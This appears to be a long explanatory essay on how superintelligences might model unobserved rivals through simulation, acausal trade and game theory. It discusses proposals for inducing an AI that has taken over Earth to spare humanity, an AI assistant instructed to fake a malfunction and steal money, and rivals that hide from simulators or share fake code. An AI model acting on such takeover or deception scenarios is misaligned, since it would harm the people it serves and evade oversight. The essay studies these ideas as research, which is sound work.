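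If Critch is right, an agent could get much of the benefit of acausal cooperation without detailed models of anyone. Oesterheld's proposal already replaces individual rivals with a distribution of values, and Critch's replaces much of that distribution with a few simple rules. But the case for any particular rule is still weak. Critch leaves the full argument about boundaries for another time, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically. A very powerful agent might also see little to gain from them. To know whether other superintelligences would reward its restraint, it would again need to know about their population, in particular how many were able to reward it.

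### Who might be running the agent

Bostrom thinks the agent may suspect that it is living in a simulation. If it is, the simulator might be a descendant of humanity, a paperclip maximiser looking for likely rivals (as Miller and Turchin propose), or something with no interest in the agent. Each would respond differently to what the agent does, so an agent that takes the possibility seriously has reason to ask what sorts of superintelligence would simulate an AI like it, and why.

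This gives even a causal reasoner a motive to think about minds it will never observe. Suppose B decides whether to make paperclips by simulating A and seeing whether the simulated A makes diamonds. A cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, making diamonds causes B to make 300 real paperclips and uses up no real carbon. If it is the original, making diamonds loses 100 paperclips. A causal reasoner that cares about paperclips in B's world should therefore make diamonds if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is above 25 per cent. Oesterheld points out that causal decision theory can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

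An evidential reasoner that starts simulating other civilisations gains evidence that civilisations in general do so, and hence that it is in a simulation itself. Oesterheld credits the writer Paul Almond with this argument, but notes that the effect may be negligible. If each civilisation that runs simulations runs a vast number of them, most agents in this position are simulated regardless of what this one decides.

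### One planet for ten

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that people could use this uncertainty to protect themselves. Versions of the idea go back at least to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. In Matolcsi's version, a future human civilisation that has aligned its AI runs many simulations of societies that are about to build their own. If an AI takes over in a simulation, the civilisation gives it 10 planets in the real universe if it leaves the humans in peace, and at best a computer to run on if it harms them.

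An AI that has just taken over the real Earth cannot be sure whether it is in one of these simulations. If it spares the humans, it loses one planet in the real world but gains 10 in a simulation. For an AI that values every planet equally, sparing them is worthwhile if the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11. Suppose civilisations like ours succeed half the time and run two simulations each time they do. Then two-thirds of the AIs that seem to have taken over a planet are in simulations, and an AI that spares the humans gains more than six planets on average.

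The AI might give up more than one planet by leaving people alive, because doing so could slow its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. Allowing for aliens who might get there first, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year. He believes enough people would want to save their families and friends that a successful civilisation could offer one part in ten million.

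The offer gives the AI a reason to model its possible simulators, but it also limits how well the AI should model them. To earn the reward, the AI must bind itself to leave humans alone before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it starts testing the hypothesis first, it gets nothing, so it has to act on a rough guess about who the simulators are. Matolcsi admits that the guess might be no help, because so many kinds of simulator are possible. If as many would reward the AI for sparing humans as for doing the opposite, their offers cancel out and the AI might as well take the planet. He thinks this unlikely, since successful humans would have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history.

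### Singling out one civilisation

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop functional decision theory, had already argued against weaker versions of the proposal. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he also doubts the strong one. He points out that someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance of success without thinking that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches of a quantum universe, because the outcome may be almost settled already, with nobody yet knowing which way. If success would now take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the survivors occupy only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the branches, so they would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets for each planet an AI gave up elsewhere.

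Running more simulations does not get around this. If the survivors give 10 planets per simulation, doubling the number of simulations doubles the number of planets they must give up, and the AI should care about the total on offer across all the branches. Matolcsi replies that the relevant civilisations could include any that resembled ours 200 years ago, not only those that split off recently, and that their chances may have been much better. This helps if the AI chooses the policy that looked best before it knew who had won. But if it takes humanity's failure as given and counts only the branches that were still open shortly beforehand, there may be almost no survivors to give it planets.

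Soares's other main objection is that the survivors would not know which AI to reward. One branch might produce a paperclip maximiser and another an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. Suppose that 1,000 kinds of AI look equally plausible to the survivors, but only one of them arises outside a simulation. If the survivors divide their simulations evenly among the kinds, only one simulation in 1,000 will contain an AI of that kind. An AI that knew it was of that kind would ignore the other simulations, so the survivors would need 1,000 times as many simulations and planets to influence it. Each further yes-or-no detail that they couldn't settle would double the number again.

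Matolcsi answers that the AI doesn't know either. It observes a planet with a certain gravity and makers with certain names, but it cannot work out whether physics would produce such a world or only a simulator would invent it. The details are equally surprising in both cases, so they don't change the odds. In the example, an AI that could not tell which of the 1,000 kinds was real would have to count all the simulations. Soares responds that even an AI without the computing power to check should prefer the simplest explanation of what it sees, which is that it is an ordinary product of physics. He concedes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should treat such hypotheses.

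Their disagreement comes down to whether the AI knows more than its simulators about which worlds physics produces. A newly built AI probably doesn't, since the simulators would be far more advanced. That favours Matolcsi, though Soares's appeal to simplicity could still make the AI think a simulation less likely. The argument also gives the simulators a reason to want good models, since predicting more accurately which AIs really arise would let them waste fewer planets on AIs that don't.

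Soares expects ordinary trade with aliens to matter more. An AI that destroys humanity could keep a record of human minds and sell it to aliens it meets later, some of whom would pay for it. This requires no simulations or unusual decision theory, and it gives the AI a reason to think about what those aliens might buy. The aliens might not treat the people they bought as those people would wish. Matolcsi must also assume that the survivors will choose to pay, and Soares suspects that they would find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi says he would pay from his own share and thinks enough others would join him.

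### Which motives survive

The table shows which reasons for studying unreachable rivals each decision theory accepts, for an agent whose goal extends to wherever those rivals are.

| Reason to study them | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cooperate with agents that think alike | Only with copies made after it commits | Yes, if the correlations are strong enough | Yes, if they use the same decision procedure |
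| To trade with agents that predict it | Only if the prediction comes after it commits, or if it may be the simulation used to make it | Yes, unless it already knows what they will do | Yes |
| To follow norms common among distant agents | No | Yes, if following them is evidence that others will | Yes, if others' compliance depends on the same reasoning |
| To earn a reward from a possible simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

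The simulator is the only one of these rivals that the agent has a reason to consider under all three theories. It also matters to more kinds of agent. An agent that cares only about its home planet has no use for paperclips or diamonds beyond its horizon, but it would still want to know about a simulator that could switch the planet off. However, the agent must think such a simulator reasonably likely and have some idea of what it would reward. The other motives give an agent more to learn, because they involve what superintelligences across the whole universe want, but a strict causal reasoner would ignore almost all of it.

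An agent unsure which decision theory is right might still help distant agents. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that evidential decision theory is correct. Helping would certainly lose it 100 paperclips but, under evidential decision theory, would gain it 10,000 because there are so many potential partners. If the agent weights each theory's estimate by the probability that the theory is correct, the gain counts as 1,000 paperclips and it should help. Oesterheld mentions this way of handling the uncertainty, under which even a small doubt about causal decision theory is enough to justify helping if the universe is large enough.

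## How an agent could learn about superintelligences it has not observed

To prepare for neighbours, cooperate with distant minds or earn a simulator's reward, an agent needs some idea of what unobserved superintelligences are like. It can look for traces of them in the sky, study the people who made it, reason from physics and game theory, build rough statistical models, or simulate other civilisations to see what they create.

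| Method | What the agent needs | What it can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the sky | Telescopes and time | Where large civilisations are and how fast they spread | Shows little about goals and can miss quiet civilisations |
| Studying its own makers | Records of their biology, history and AI research | How one species came to build a superintelligence | One case doesn't show how much cases vary |
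| Reasoning from physics and game theory | Computing time | What a rival could do, and what it would do given its goals | Leaves the goals open |
| Rough statistical models | Estimates of a few key quantities | How many rivals to expect, and when and where | The results are no better than the estimates |
| Detailed simulation | Much more computing, and accurate physics and biology | Which superintelligences each kind of civilisation tends to build | Uses far more resources per case, and may be dangerous if it includes a superintelligence |

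### What the agent can learn without simulating anyone

Astronomy gives the most direct evidence, but light takes so long to arrive that the evidence is out of date, and it reveals little about motives. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that every computer must radiate waste heat, which makes heat one of the few testable signs of a civilisation that sends no signals. The post also describes a proposal that advanced civilisations might keep computing to a minimum for billions of years, until the universe is cooler and each calculation takes less energy, in which case they would give off little heat in the meantime. Even a clear detection would show only that something was computing, and the agent would still have to guess what the computation was for.

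The agent knows far more about its own makers than about any alien civilization, but it can't tell from a single case whether its makers were typical. They are also a biased sample, because any superintelligence that asks the question will find that its makers built one, however rarely that happens.

One civilisation can build many different AIs, however. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests of whether written principles can steer the attitudes of several language models. Different families of models tended towards different positions, and the principles did not easily shift their human-centred outlook. If superintelligences are like these models, an agent could learn something about a rival from knowing who made it, but not enough to determine the rival's goals. The comparison is loose, since today's language models learn from human writing and a superintelligence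 might retain much less of its makers' outlook.

Physics limits what any rival can do, including how fast it can travel. An agent can use game theory to predict what a rival will do if it knows the rival's goals, beliefs and options. A chess player can predict a perfect opponent's moves in a simple endgame, but only by assuming that the opponent is trying to win.

A superintelligence could learn more from theory if superintelligences tended to have the same goals. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom raises the possibility that most failures to align an AI produce AIs "misaligned" in the same direction. A superintelligence that came from such a failure could then infer what most of its rivals want from its own goal. Bostrom also raises the opposite possibility, that superintelligences with humanlike origins have unusual values. The differences between language models are weak evidence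 against a single shared direction, at least among AIs as limited as today's.

Evolutionary theory might narrow the range of goals further. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that forecasting the values of expanding aliens is no harder than modelling how they spread, and that biologists have already drawn conclusions about how aliens might evolve. A commenter on *The (short) case* doubted that people need to work on this, because a superintelligence descended from humanity will be better at it. If so, a superintelligence might learn a good deal about its rivals from biology and careful thought alone.

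A statistical model turns such knowledge into numbers. The model of grabby civilisations by Hanson and colleagues does this for dates and distances, but it doesn't cover goals. An agent could add estimates of how often each kind of species builds each kind of AI, but it would need a source for them. A slightly richer approach uses artificial characters. Jin (2024) had agents based on language models play alien civilisations in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*. These characters need very little computing, but they draw on what people have written about aliens, so they may be a poor guide to real ones.

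### Tallinn's tree of histories

The superintelligence in Tallinn's talk wants someone to communicate with and has to decide which minds to simulate. Its search goes as follows:

1. It simulates one history until that history produces a superintelligence.
2. It goes back one step, changes something and runs forward again, which gives a slightly different superintelligence.
3. It goes back two steps and does the same, then three, and so on.
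4. From all the superintelligences it has produced, it picks those that seem most interesting and useful as partners.

Programmers call this a tree search, because the histories share a trunk and divide into branches. Tallinn compares it to making a video, then erasing the last frame and drawing it differently, then erasing the last two frames and redrawing those. The method saves work because the agent computes any shared past only once.

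Suppose each history has ten stages and every branch splits in two at each stage, so the tree ends in 1,024 superintelligences. Simulating their histories separately would take 10,240 stages of computing, while simulating them as a tree takes 2,046. About half of this computing is for the final stage, and about seven-eighths is for the last three. Tallinn uses this concentration in the late stages to explain why people find themselves living shortly before the arrival of superintelligence.

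The tree is better for finding possible partners than for learning which ones exist. If the first stage contains humans, then humans build all 1,024 superintelligences, and the agent learns nothing about what other species would build. Choosing the most interesting results adds another bias, because an interesting mind can be extremely rare. Tallinn says that if two superintelligences interact with accurate simulations of each other, the result could be indistinguishable from real communication. This requires that the partner exists and has also chosen the agent, so the agent also needs to know how common each kind of mind is.

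### Miller and Turchin's sample of civilisations

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) describe surveys of this kind in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, which Turchin worked on before *Our Reality*. An alien intelligence would run what they call "Fermi simulations" to find out how common different civilisations are and so explain why it sees none. They also describe simulations of the origin of AI, which an agent could use to learn which other AIs exist, either to trade with those it can't contact or to find out what proportion of them might cause suffering on an enormous scale.

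*Our Reality* turns this into a survey of the rivals an expanding paperclip maximiser will meet:

1. The agent chooses a range of civilisations that evolution could have produced, with more runs for those that arise early in the universe's history.
2. It simulates each civilisation as it approaches the creation of a superintelligence.
3. It infers what that superintelligence would be like, preferably without running it.
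4. It counts how often each kind of superintelligence comes up and uses the results to plan its defences and its dealings with others.
5. It ends the run or resets it once the outcome is clear.

Miller and Turchin stop short of running the superintelligence because that would take more computing power and because a simulated superintelligence might find a way to affect the real world.

They start from biological life because, they argue, there are far fewer possible evolved minds than possible artificial ones. An agent that picked AI designs at random would spend nearly all its time on designs that nobody would build. Evolution rules out most possible makers of AI, since their ancestors had to survive and reproduce, and a species that builds computers must also be able to pass on knowledge. By simulating the makers, the agent can concentrate on AIs that somebody might create.

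But the agent faces much of that variety again when it works out which AI each civilisation would build. A single species might create any of many different AIs, depending on which company finishes first or how a training run turns out. Miller and Turchin accept this, and expect the simulator to run more variants of a civilisation when it is less certain which AI that civilisation would build.

A commenter on the post objected that a superintelligence would keep developing long after the simulation had to stop, so studying its makers to predict its behaviour would be like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. That comparison is too pessimistic if Bostrom is right that agents usually protect their final goals from change. Unlike bacteria, which did not choose what their distant descendants would want, a new superintelligence might deliberately keep its original goal while its abilities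 grew. Studying its makers would then reveal more about what it wants than about its technology or tactics.

### Spending effort where the outcome is uncertain

Another commenter on *Our Reality* suggested that the agent might use importance sampling, a statistical method that concentrates on the cases that most affect the answer, instead of simulating every civilisation equally often.

Suppose a programmer wants to know how much money a poker program wins per hand, on average, against a group of other programs. The simplest way is to play 100 million hands and take the average. But many of those hands reveal almost nothing. If the program always folds a seven and a two in a certain position, playing that deal another thousand times gives the same result. The commenter proposed a more efficient method:

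1. Deal 100,000 starting hands and play each one out 100 times.
2. Pick the 10,000 starting hands whose results vary most, and play each of those 1,000 times.
3. Find out which of the next cards on the table cause the most variation, and concentrate on those.
4. Do the same at every later decision in the game.

The first two steps use 20 million hands in total. A pair of aces that makes everyone else fold wins a small, predictable amount, so it needs few repetitions. A king and queen of the same suit may win or lose a great deal against a strong bet, so extra repetitions improve the estimate. At the end, the programmer has to weight the results by how often each situation comes up in real play, so that the hands with extra repetitions don't count for too much.

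The same method works for civilisations. Suppose half of all species are cautious and build a hostile AI 1 per cent of the time, while the other half are reckless and do so 50 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't know these figures and wants to learn what share of AIs are hostile. With 600 simulations, it gets the most precise estimate by simulating about 100 cautious species and 500 reckless ones. An equal split would need about 870 simulations to be as precise. A plain count of the 600 results would give an estimate of 42 per cent on average. To correct for the oversampling of reckless species, the agent counts each cautious species three times and each reckless one 0.6 times. The estimate then averages 25.5 per cent, which is the true share.

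This resembles Miller and Turchin's explanation of why humanity is racing to build a dangerous AI, which is that a simulator has less need to simulate saner species because their AIs vary less. The commenter who brought up poker also concluded that if our world is part of such a sample, important events should often depend on coincidences that could easily have gone the other way. The commenter had joked about this when a bullet narrowly missed Donald Trump. But unsimulated histories contain narrow escapes too, and people remember them better than events that were never in doubt. To use such coincidences as evidence, we would need to know how common they are in unsimulated worlds.

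### How much detail a prediction needs

The simulators Bostrom describes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) compute only enough detail to make the world seem real to the people in it. They fill in more when somebody looks, and fix mistakes by editing memories or restarting from a saved point. Bostrom noted in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that the computing power needed for the surroundings depends on how much of the world the simulation covers and in how much detail. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe would take at least 10⁶⁰ times as much computing power as one human mind.

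An agent that simulates a world to study its rivals needs to make it convincing only where that affects which AI the inhabitants build. It could leave distant galaxies blank if nobody's plans depended on them, but it would have to get computer hardware roughly right, because hardware affects which AIs are possible. One commenter on *Our Reality* proposed simulating in detail only the brains of the people who make the key decisions about AI, and using rougher models for everyone else.

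If the inhabitants discovered by experiment that they were in a simulation, they might behave differently from real people and spoil the prediction. Bostrom thinks that just arguing about the possibility would not have this effect, because people in unsimulated civilisations have the same arguments.

If the agent can leave most of the world out of its simulation, it may be able to leave out the people too. A commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that engineers simulate cars and aeroplanes using regularities that enormously reduce the work, rather than molecule by molecule. With the resources needed for one detailed simulation of Earth, the agent could run a huge number of simplified models that might predict roughly the same AI. Miller and Turchin list this possibility among the ways their thesis could be false.

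Tallinn suggests that detailed simulation might be necessary, because in a universe that runs like a computer program, even a superintelligence might be unable to make predictions any other way. This argument is most convincing if the agent wants to know exactly what one particular civilisation will do, since small events can have large effects. A survey needs only the frequencies of different outcomes, which may be much easier to predict. Tallinn gives an example elsewhere in the talk: astronomers can predict the paths of planets without following individual atoms, because the atoms' motions mostly cancel out.

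Still, an agent that used only simplified models would not know which details it could safely leave out. It could find out by comparing some simplified runs with detailed ones. Suppose it wants to know what share of AIs are hostile, and the true answer is about half. It has enough computing power to run 1,000 detailed simulations or 10 million simplified ones.

| How the agent uses its computing power | Typical error from chance | Remaining problem |
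|---|---|---|
| 1,000 detailed runs | About 1.6 percentage points | None, if the detailed runs are accurate |
| 10 million simplified runs | Under 0.02 percentage points | A systematic error of unknown size |
| 900 detailed runs, each paired with a simplified one, and about a million more simplified runs | About 0.75 percentage points | None, if the detailed runs are accurate |

The last row assumes that the two kinds of run agree in 95 per cent of pairs. The agent uses the pairs to measure how far the simplified model is off, then corrects the result of the other million simplified runs. It would need about 4,500 detailed runs to be as accurate using detailed runs alone. More accurate simplified models reduce the need for detailed runs, although the agent may keep some as a check. The agent cannot detect a mistake that both kinds of run share, such as a false assumption about how intelligence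 evolves, by comparing them.

### What could a civilisation like ours still reveal?

Miller and Turchin allow that theory alone might make superintelligences predictable. The strongest reply is that a rival's goals depend on accidents of its makers' history that theory doesn't determine. If different makers often produce different goals, simulating those makers could be useful even to an agent that understood game theory perfectly. It would be much less useful if nearly all alignment failures led to the same goal, or if rivals made the same choices about war and trade whatever their goals.

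The agent might also learn nothing new from such simulations. One commenter doubted that humans are clever enough to invent a kind of superintelligence that the simulator hasn't already seen or thought of. Another asked how often a civilisation able to run such a simulation would have anything to learn from it. Someone in the discussion replied that each simulation takes few resources compared with the value of learning about possible enemies and trading partners.

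A survey can be useful without finding anything new. The thousandth person in an opinion poll gives an answer that others have already given, but still makes the estimate more accurate. Similarly, a simulator that already knows every kind of AI that civilisations build may still want to know how common each kind is.

However, the benefit of extra runs shrinks quickly. If about half of all AIs are hostile, an agent can estimate that share from 2,500 independent runs with a typical error of one percentage point. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes 250,000 runs. An agent deciding how heavily to arm might not need that much accuracy. Rare but very dangerous rivals could justify more runs, since an AI that arises once in a million civilisations would probably not appear in the first 2,500.

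In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin argue that humans might also notice things that a superintelligence has missed. They point to AlphaZero, which plays the board game Go better than any human, but which researchers made blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones to the board. This shows that a very capable system can have weaknesses it doesn't detect. But a superintelligence that wanted to find its weaknesses could build far better testers than people, without needing to simulate human history.

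### Do people today live in such a simulation?

Both schemes imply that if superintelligences simulate a great many civilisations that are about to build AI, most people who seem to live at such a time may be in simulations.

The reasoning builds on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it becomes technologically mature, mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of their past, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Studying rivals gives superintelligences a motive to run simulations, which makes the second possibility less likely. Turchin and colleagues add that the simulators could be aliens, in which case humanity's extinction would not prevent others from simulating people like us. Bostrom agrees that the simulators could be very unlike us, but sees no clear way to estimate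 the chance of this except by speculating about their motives.

To conclude that people living shortly before a superintelligence are probably simulated, one has to accept these premises:

- Some superintelligences simulate civilisations that are about to create a superintelligence.
- The simulations contain conscious people with experiences like ours.
- These people greatly outnumber the unsimulated people who have such experiences.
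- People who can't tell which group they belong to should think they are probably in the larger one.

The numbers don't have to be enormous. Suppose a fraction f of real civilisations leads to a superintelligence that runs N simulations, and each simulation has as many conscious people at our stage as a real civilisation. Then the share of those people who live in simulations is:

fN / (1 + fN)

If one civilisation in 10 leads to such a superintelligence and each superintelligence runs 2,500 simulations, the share is 99.6 per cent. If only one in 10,000 does, the share falls to 20 per cent. Harris explains in *Summary*, an account of a working paper by Teruji Thomas, that the argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest. Nobody has direct evidence about f or N, and much of this section covers reasons why N might be small.

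In 2012, a commenter raised a further difficulty with Tallinn's version. If the number of simulated people grows exponentially until the superintelligence appears, most of them should live right at the end. We should then expect to be a fraction of a second from its appearance, but we seem to be years away. If the number of branches doubled every second, half of all simulated moments would fall in the last second, and only about one in a thousand would come more than ten seconds before the end. Even if superintelligence were only a year away, we would be more than 31 million seconds from the end.

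Tallinn's tree could branch much more slowly. If the number of branches doubled every ten years, half of all simulated moments would come more than ten years before the end, and our position would be unremarkable. But the choices that shape an AI's goals may come mostly in its last months of development, so an efficient search would branch most often then. Miller and Turchin's scheme avoids the problem because it doesn't involve branching. They suggest that most of human history is fake, so a simulation could begin just decades before the superintelligence, and everyone in it would live near the end.

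Even in a suitable tree, knowing what stage we have reached tells us little about how soon superintelligence will arrive unless we settle which assumption to use. Suppose one tree ends at our stage, with eight civilisations there, while another also has eight at our stage but continues to a later stage with 16 more. Both trees have the same number of observers in our position, so the self-indication assumption gives no reason to prefer the one that ends now. Under the self-sampling assumption, if the group includes everyone in the tree, our position is about twice as likely in the shorter tree, because civilisations at our stage make up a larger share of it.

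Consciousness poses a problem for both schemes. Miller and Turchin concede that efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers. Turchin and colleagues had already argued that if consciousness takes a lot of computing and adds nothing to the predictions, most simulators will leave it out. Being conscious would then be evidence that we are not simulated. They also mention the possibility that consciousness is a side effect of computation, so that any model detailed enough to predict a person's decisions would be conscious too, but nobody knows which view is right.

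Bostrom suggests that simulators may be especially interested in exceptional or influential people and may simulate background characters without giving them conscious experience. If so, the head of an AI company would have more reason to suspect that they are in a simulation than someone whose decisions hardly affect AI.

Counting simulations instead of people also becomes misleading. A million simplified runs with 1,000 conscious decision-makers each would contain a billion conscious people, while a single detailed run of today's Earth would contain about eight billion. Most simulated people could therefore live in the few detailed runs that the agent uses to check its simplified models. But if the agent doesn't need detailed runs, and its simplified models contain nobody who is conscious, it could study its rivals extensively without raising the probability that we live in a simulation.

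## Rivals that expect to be modelled

In the defence example, the agent's investigation can't change whether a hostile rival exists. But predicting a rival's behaviour is harder to separate from the behaviour itself, because a superintelligence can choose what to do knowing that somebody may be modelling it. The value of a model therefore depends partly on how the rival responds to that possibility.

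### A trust game with a simulator

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that earns no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that could use the money to make a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The table gives each side's gain or loss in thousands of dollars.

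| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks out | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble does best by making it defect. Alice can see this, so she walks out and neither of them gains anything.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sealed test environment and see whether it will cooperate. The AI either cannot tell that it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge. If Alice simulates the AI, she will trust it if it cooperates and walk out if it defects.

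A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In the cooperative equilibrium of this game, both sides randomise. If Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting Bobble without simulating it, and Bobble would then gain by defecting. A player will randomise only if its options are equally good, since otherwise it would always take the better one.

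Bobble's defection rate must therefore make Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly. Call that rate d.

- If she trusts blindly, she expects 25(1 − d) − 100d, or 25 − 125d.
- If she simulates, she expects 25(1 − d) − 7, or 18 − 25d.

These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.

Alice's behaviour must likewise make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose she trusts blindly with probability t and simulates otherwise. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whatever she does. If it defects, it gets 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, for an average of 150t. The two payoffs are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

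On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. But the old outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, a simulation is so unlikely to show that Bobble will cooperate that it isn't worth $7,000, and she walks out without running one.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the improvement extends beyond the case of Alice and Bobble. When the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, except in some games with tied payoffs.

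### Cheaper simulation and lower spending

Simulating saves Alice from a $100,000 loss 7 per cent of the time, so the information is worth $7,000 to her, which is what it costs. Kovařík and colleagues show that the value and the cost are always equal when the simulator randomises whether to simulate. If the information were worth more than it cost, she would simulate every time, and if it were worth less, she would never simulate.

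In the defence example, the value of information depended on a probability that the agent had to take as given. Here Bobble sets the probability, and Alice gains nothing on net from running the simulation because she expects $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. She does better than if she walked out only because Bobble knows she might check and behaves better as a result. A superintelligence that modelled a rival in secret could still avoid some bad deals, but it would not get this benefit from a rival unaware of being studied.

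Alice's rate of simulation depends on Bobble's payoffs, which don't change when simulation takes fewer resources. The same equations give the cooperative equilibrium when simulation takes a different amount of resources.

| Cost of one simulation | How often Bobble defects | How often Alice simulates | Alice's average spending on simulation | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $833 | $23,750 |
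| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $5,833 | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $12,500 | $6,250 |

If a simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice never simulates and always walks out. Below that, a lower price makes Bobble more honest but doesn't change how often Alice simulates, so she spends less in total. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that there are finitely many threshold prices, and that between neighbouring thresholds only the simulated player changes its behaviour as the price changes.

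Better computers would therefore not make a superintelligence in Alice's position check its rival more often, unless they brought the price of simulation below a threshold for the first time. But it would check more often if its rival had more to gain by cheating. If defecting gained Bobble $1.5 million instead of $150,000, Alice would have to simulate it 59 times out of 60 to keep it indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

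### When the ability to simulate does harm

Bobble shares its code because it wants Alice's trust. A rival whose interests are directly opposed to the agent's has no such motive. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that the option to simulate never helps the simulated player in such games. Suppose a rival picks a number from 1 to 100 and pays the agent a dollar if the agent guesses it, but collects a dollar if the guess is wrong. Without simulation, the agent wins one time in a hundred. With a free and perfect simulation, it wins every time. Such a rival would want to make itself as hard to simulate as possible, so the effort needed to model it depends partly on how well it can do that.

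In some other games, the option to simulate makes the agent worse off. In each cell of this game's table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the rival whatever the agent does. The agent knows this, so it plays down and gets 2. If the rival expects the agent to simulate it and respond, the rival can act as though it moves first. Playing left would lead the agent to play down, giving the rival 1, while playing right would lead the agent to play up, giving the rival 2. The rival therefore plays right, and the agent gets only 1. When simulation is free, both this outcome and the old one are possible. If somebody paid the agent to simulate, only this outcome would be possible.

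Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep its share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the partner accepts, because the first player wouldn't try to guess one of 456,976 possible passwords when a failed theft means prison. If the first player can easily simulate the partner choosing its password, it will steal the money. The partner foresees this and turns down the business, so each player misses out on 100.

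These results assume that the simulation is always right, that only one side can simulate, and that the simulated player cannot tell simulation from reality. A rival might share fake code, or change its code after sharing it. A distant rival would share nothing, and the agent would first have to work out what sort of mind it was dealing with.

### Rivals that leave their choices to chance

A rival could also base its choice on something nobody can predict, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. A simulation would then reveal the probability of each choice but not the choice itself. Knowing those probabilities gives no advantage against a rival that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

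Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that this can destroy the benefit of simulation in a trust game. In their version, Alice and her partner Bob each gain $20,000 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, Bob takes $100,000 from her. Simulating the robot costs $2,000 and reveals only how likely it is to cooperate. The cooperative arrangement then unravels:

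1. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust it.
2. He can keep lowering the rate until trusting the robot is worth nothing to her, which happens at 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. By the time she learns the rate, she has already paid for the simulation and cannot get the money back.
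3. Alice expects this, so she sees no point in paying $2,000 to simulate.
4. Without simulation Bob would always defect, so she walks out.

The same thing happens in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting.

Alice can avoid this problem if she has a middle option. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, which gives her and Bob $10,000 each if it cooperates and loses her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob can now lower the robot's cooperation rate only to about 88 per cent, because below that Alice would switch from full trust to partial trust and he would earn less. At that rate she expects to gain about $5,900, enough to pay for a simulation. Both make a profit in the resulting equilibrium, in which Bob usually submits this robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice alternates between simulating and trusting partially.

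Unpredictable choices can also protect cooperation. A partner that picks its password at random can let others study how it makes decisions without revealing the password. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when cooperation depends on this kind of privacy, a simulation that reveals only the probabilities of a partner's choices can leave both sides better off than a perfect simulation, which would reveal the choices themselves. An agent that wanted partners might therefore prefer limited models of them, provided the partners knew about the limits.

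### Watching a simulation together

Two agents might instead agree to watch a simulation of themselves before they act. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The trade between the makers of paperclips and diamonds has this structure.

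A single simulation isn't enough to make agents cooperate. Agents who have just watched one know that they are real and that nobody will simulate their next choice, so they defect. Their simulated copies can expect this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

The solution is to put further simulations inside the first, so that the agents in each simulation watch one of their own before they act. To prevent an endless chain, the device does not start another simulation 1 per cent of the time. Each pair sees the results of all the simulations nested below it but cannot tell whether somebody is watching it. When an agent has to choose, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is in a simulation.

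Suppose both agents follow the rule "cooperate unless anyone below has defected", and they care only about what happens in the real world. In the paperclip and diamond trade, each gains 200 if both help. A real agent that defected would get 300. But if a simulated agent defected, the pairs above it would see this and refuse to help each other, so it would lose the 200. Cooperation is stable if the chance of being in a simulation is at least one in three.

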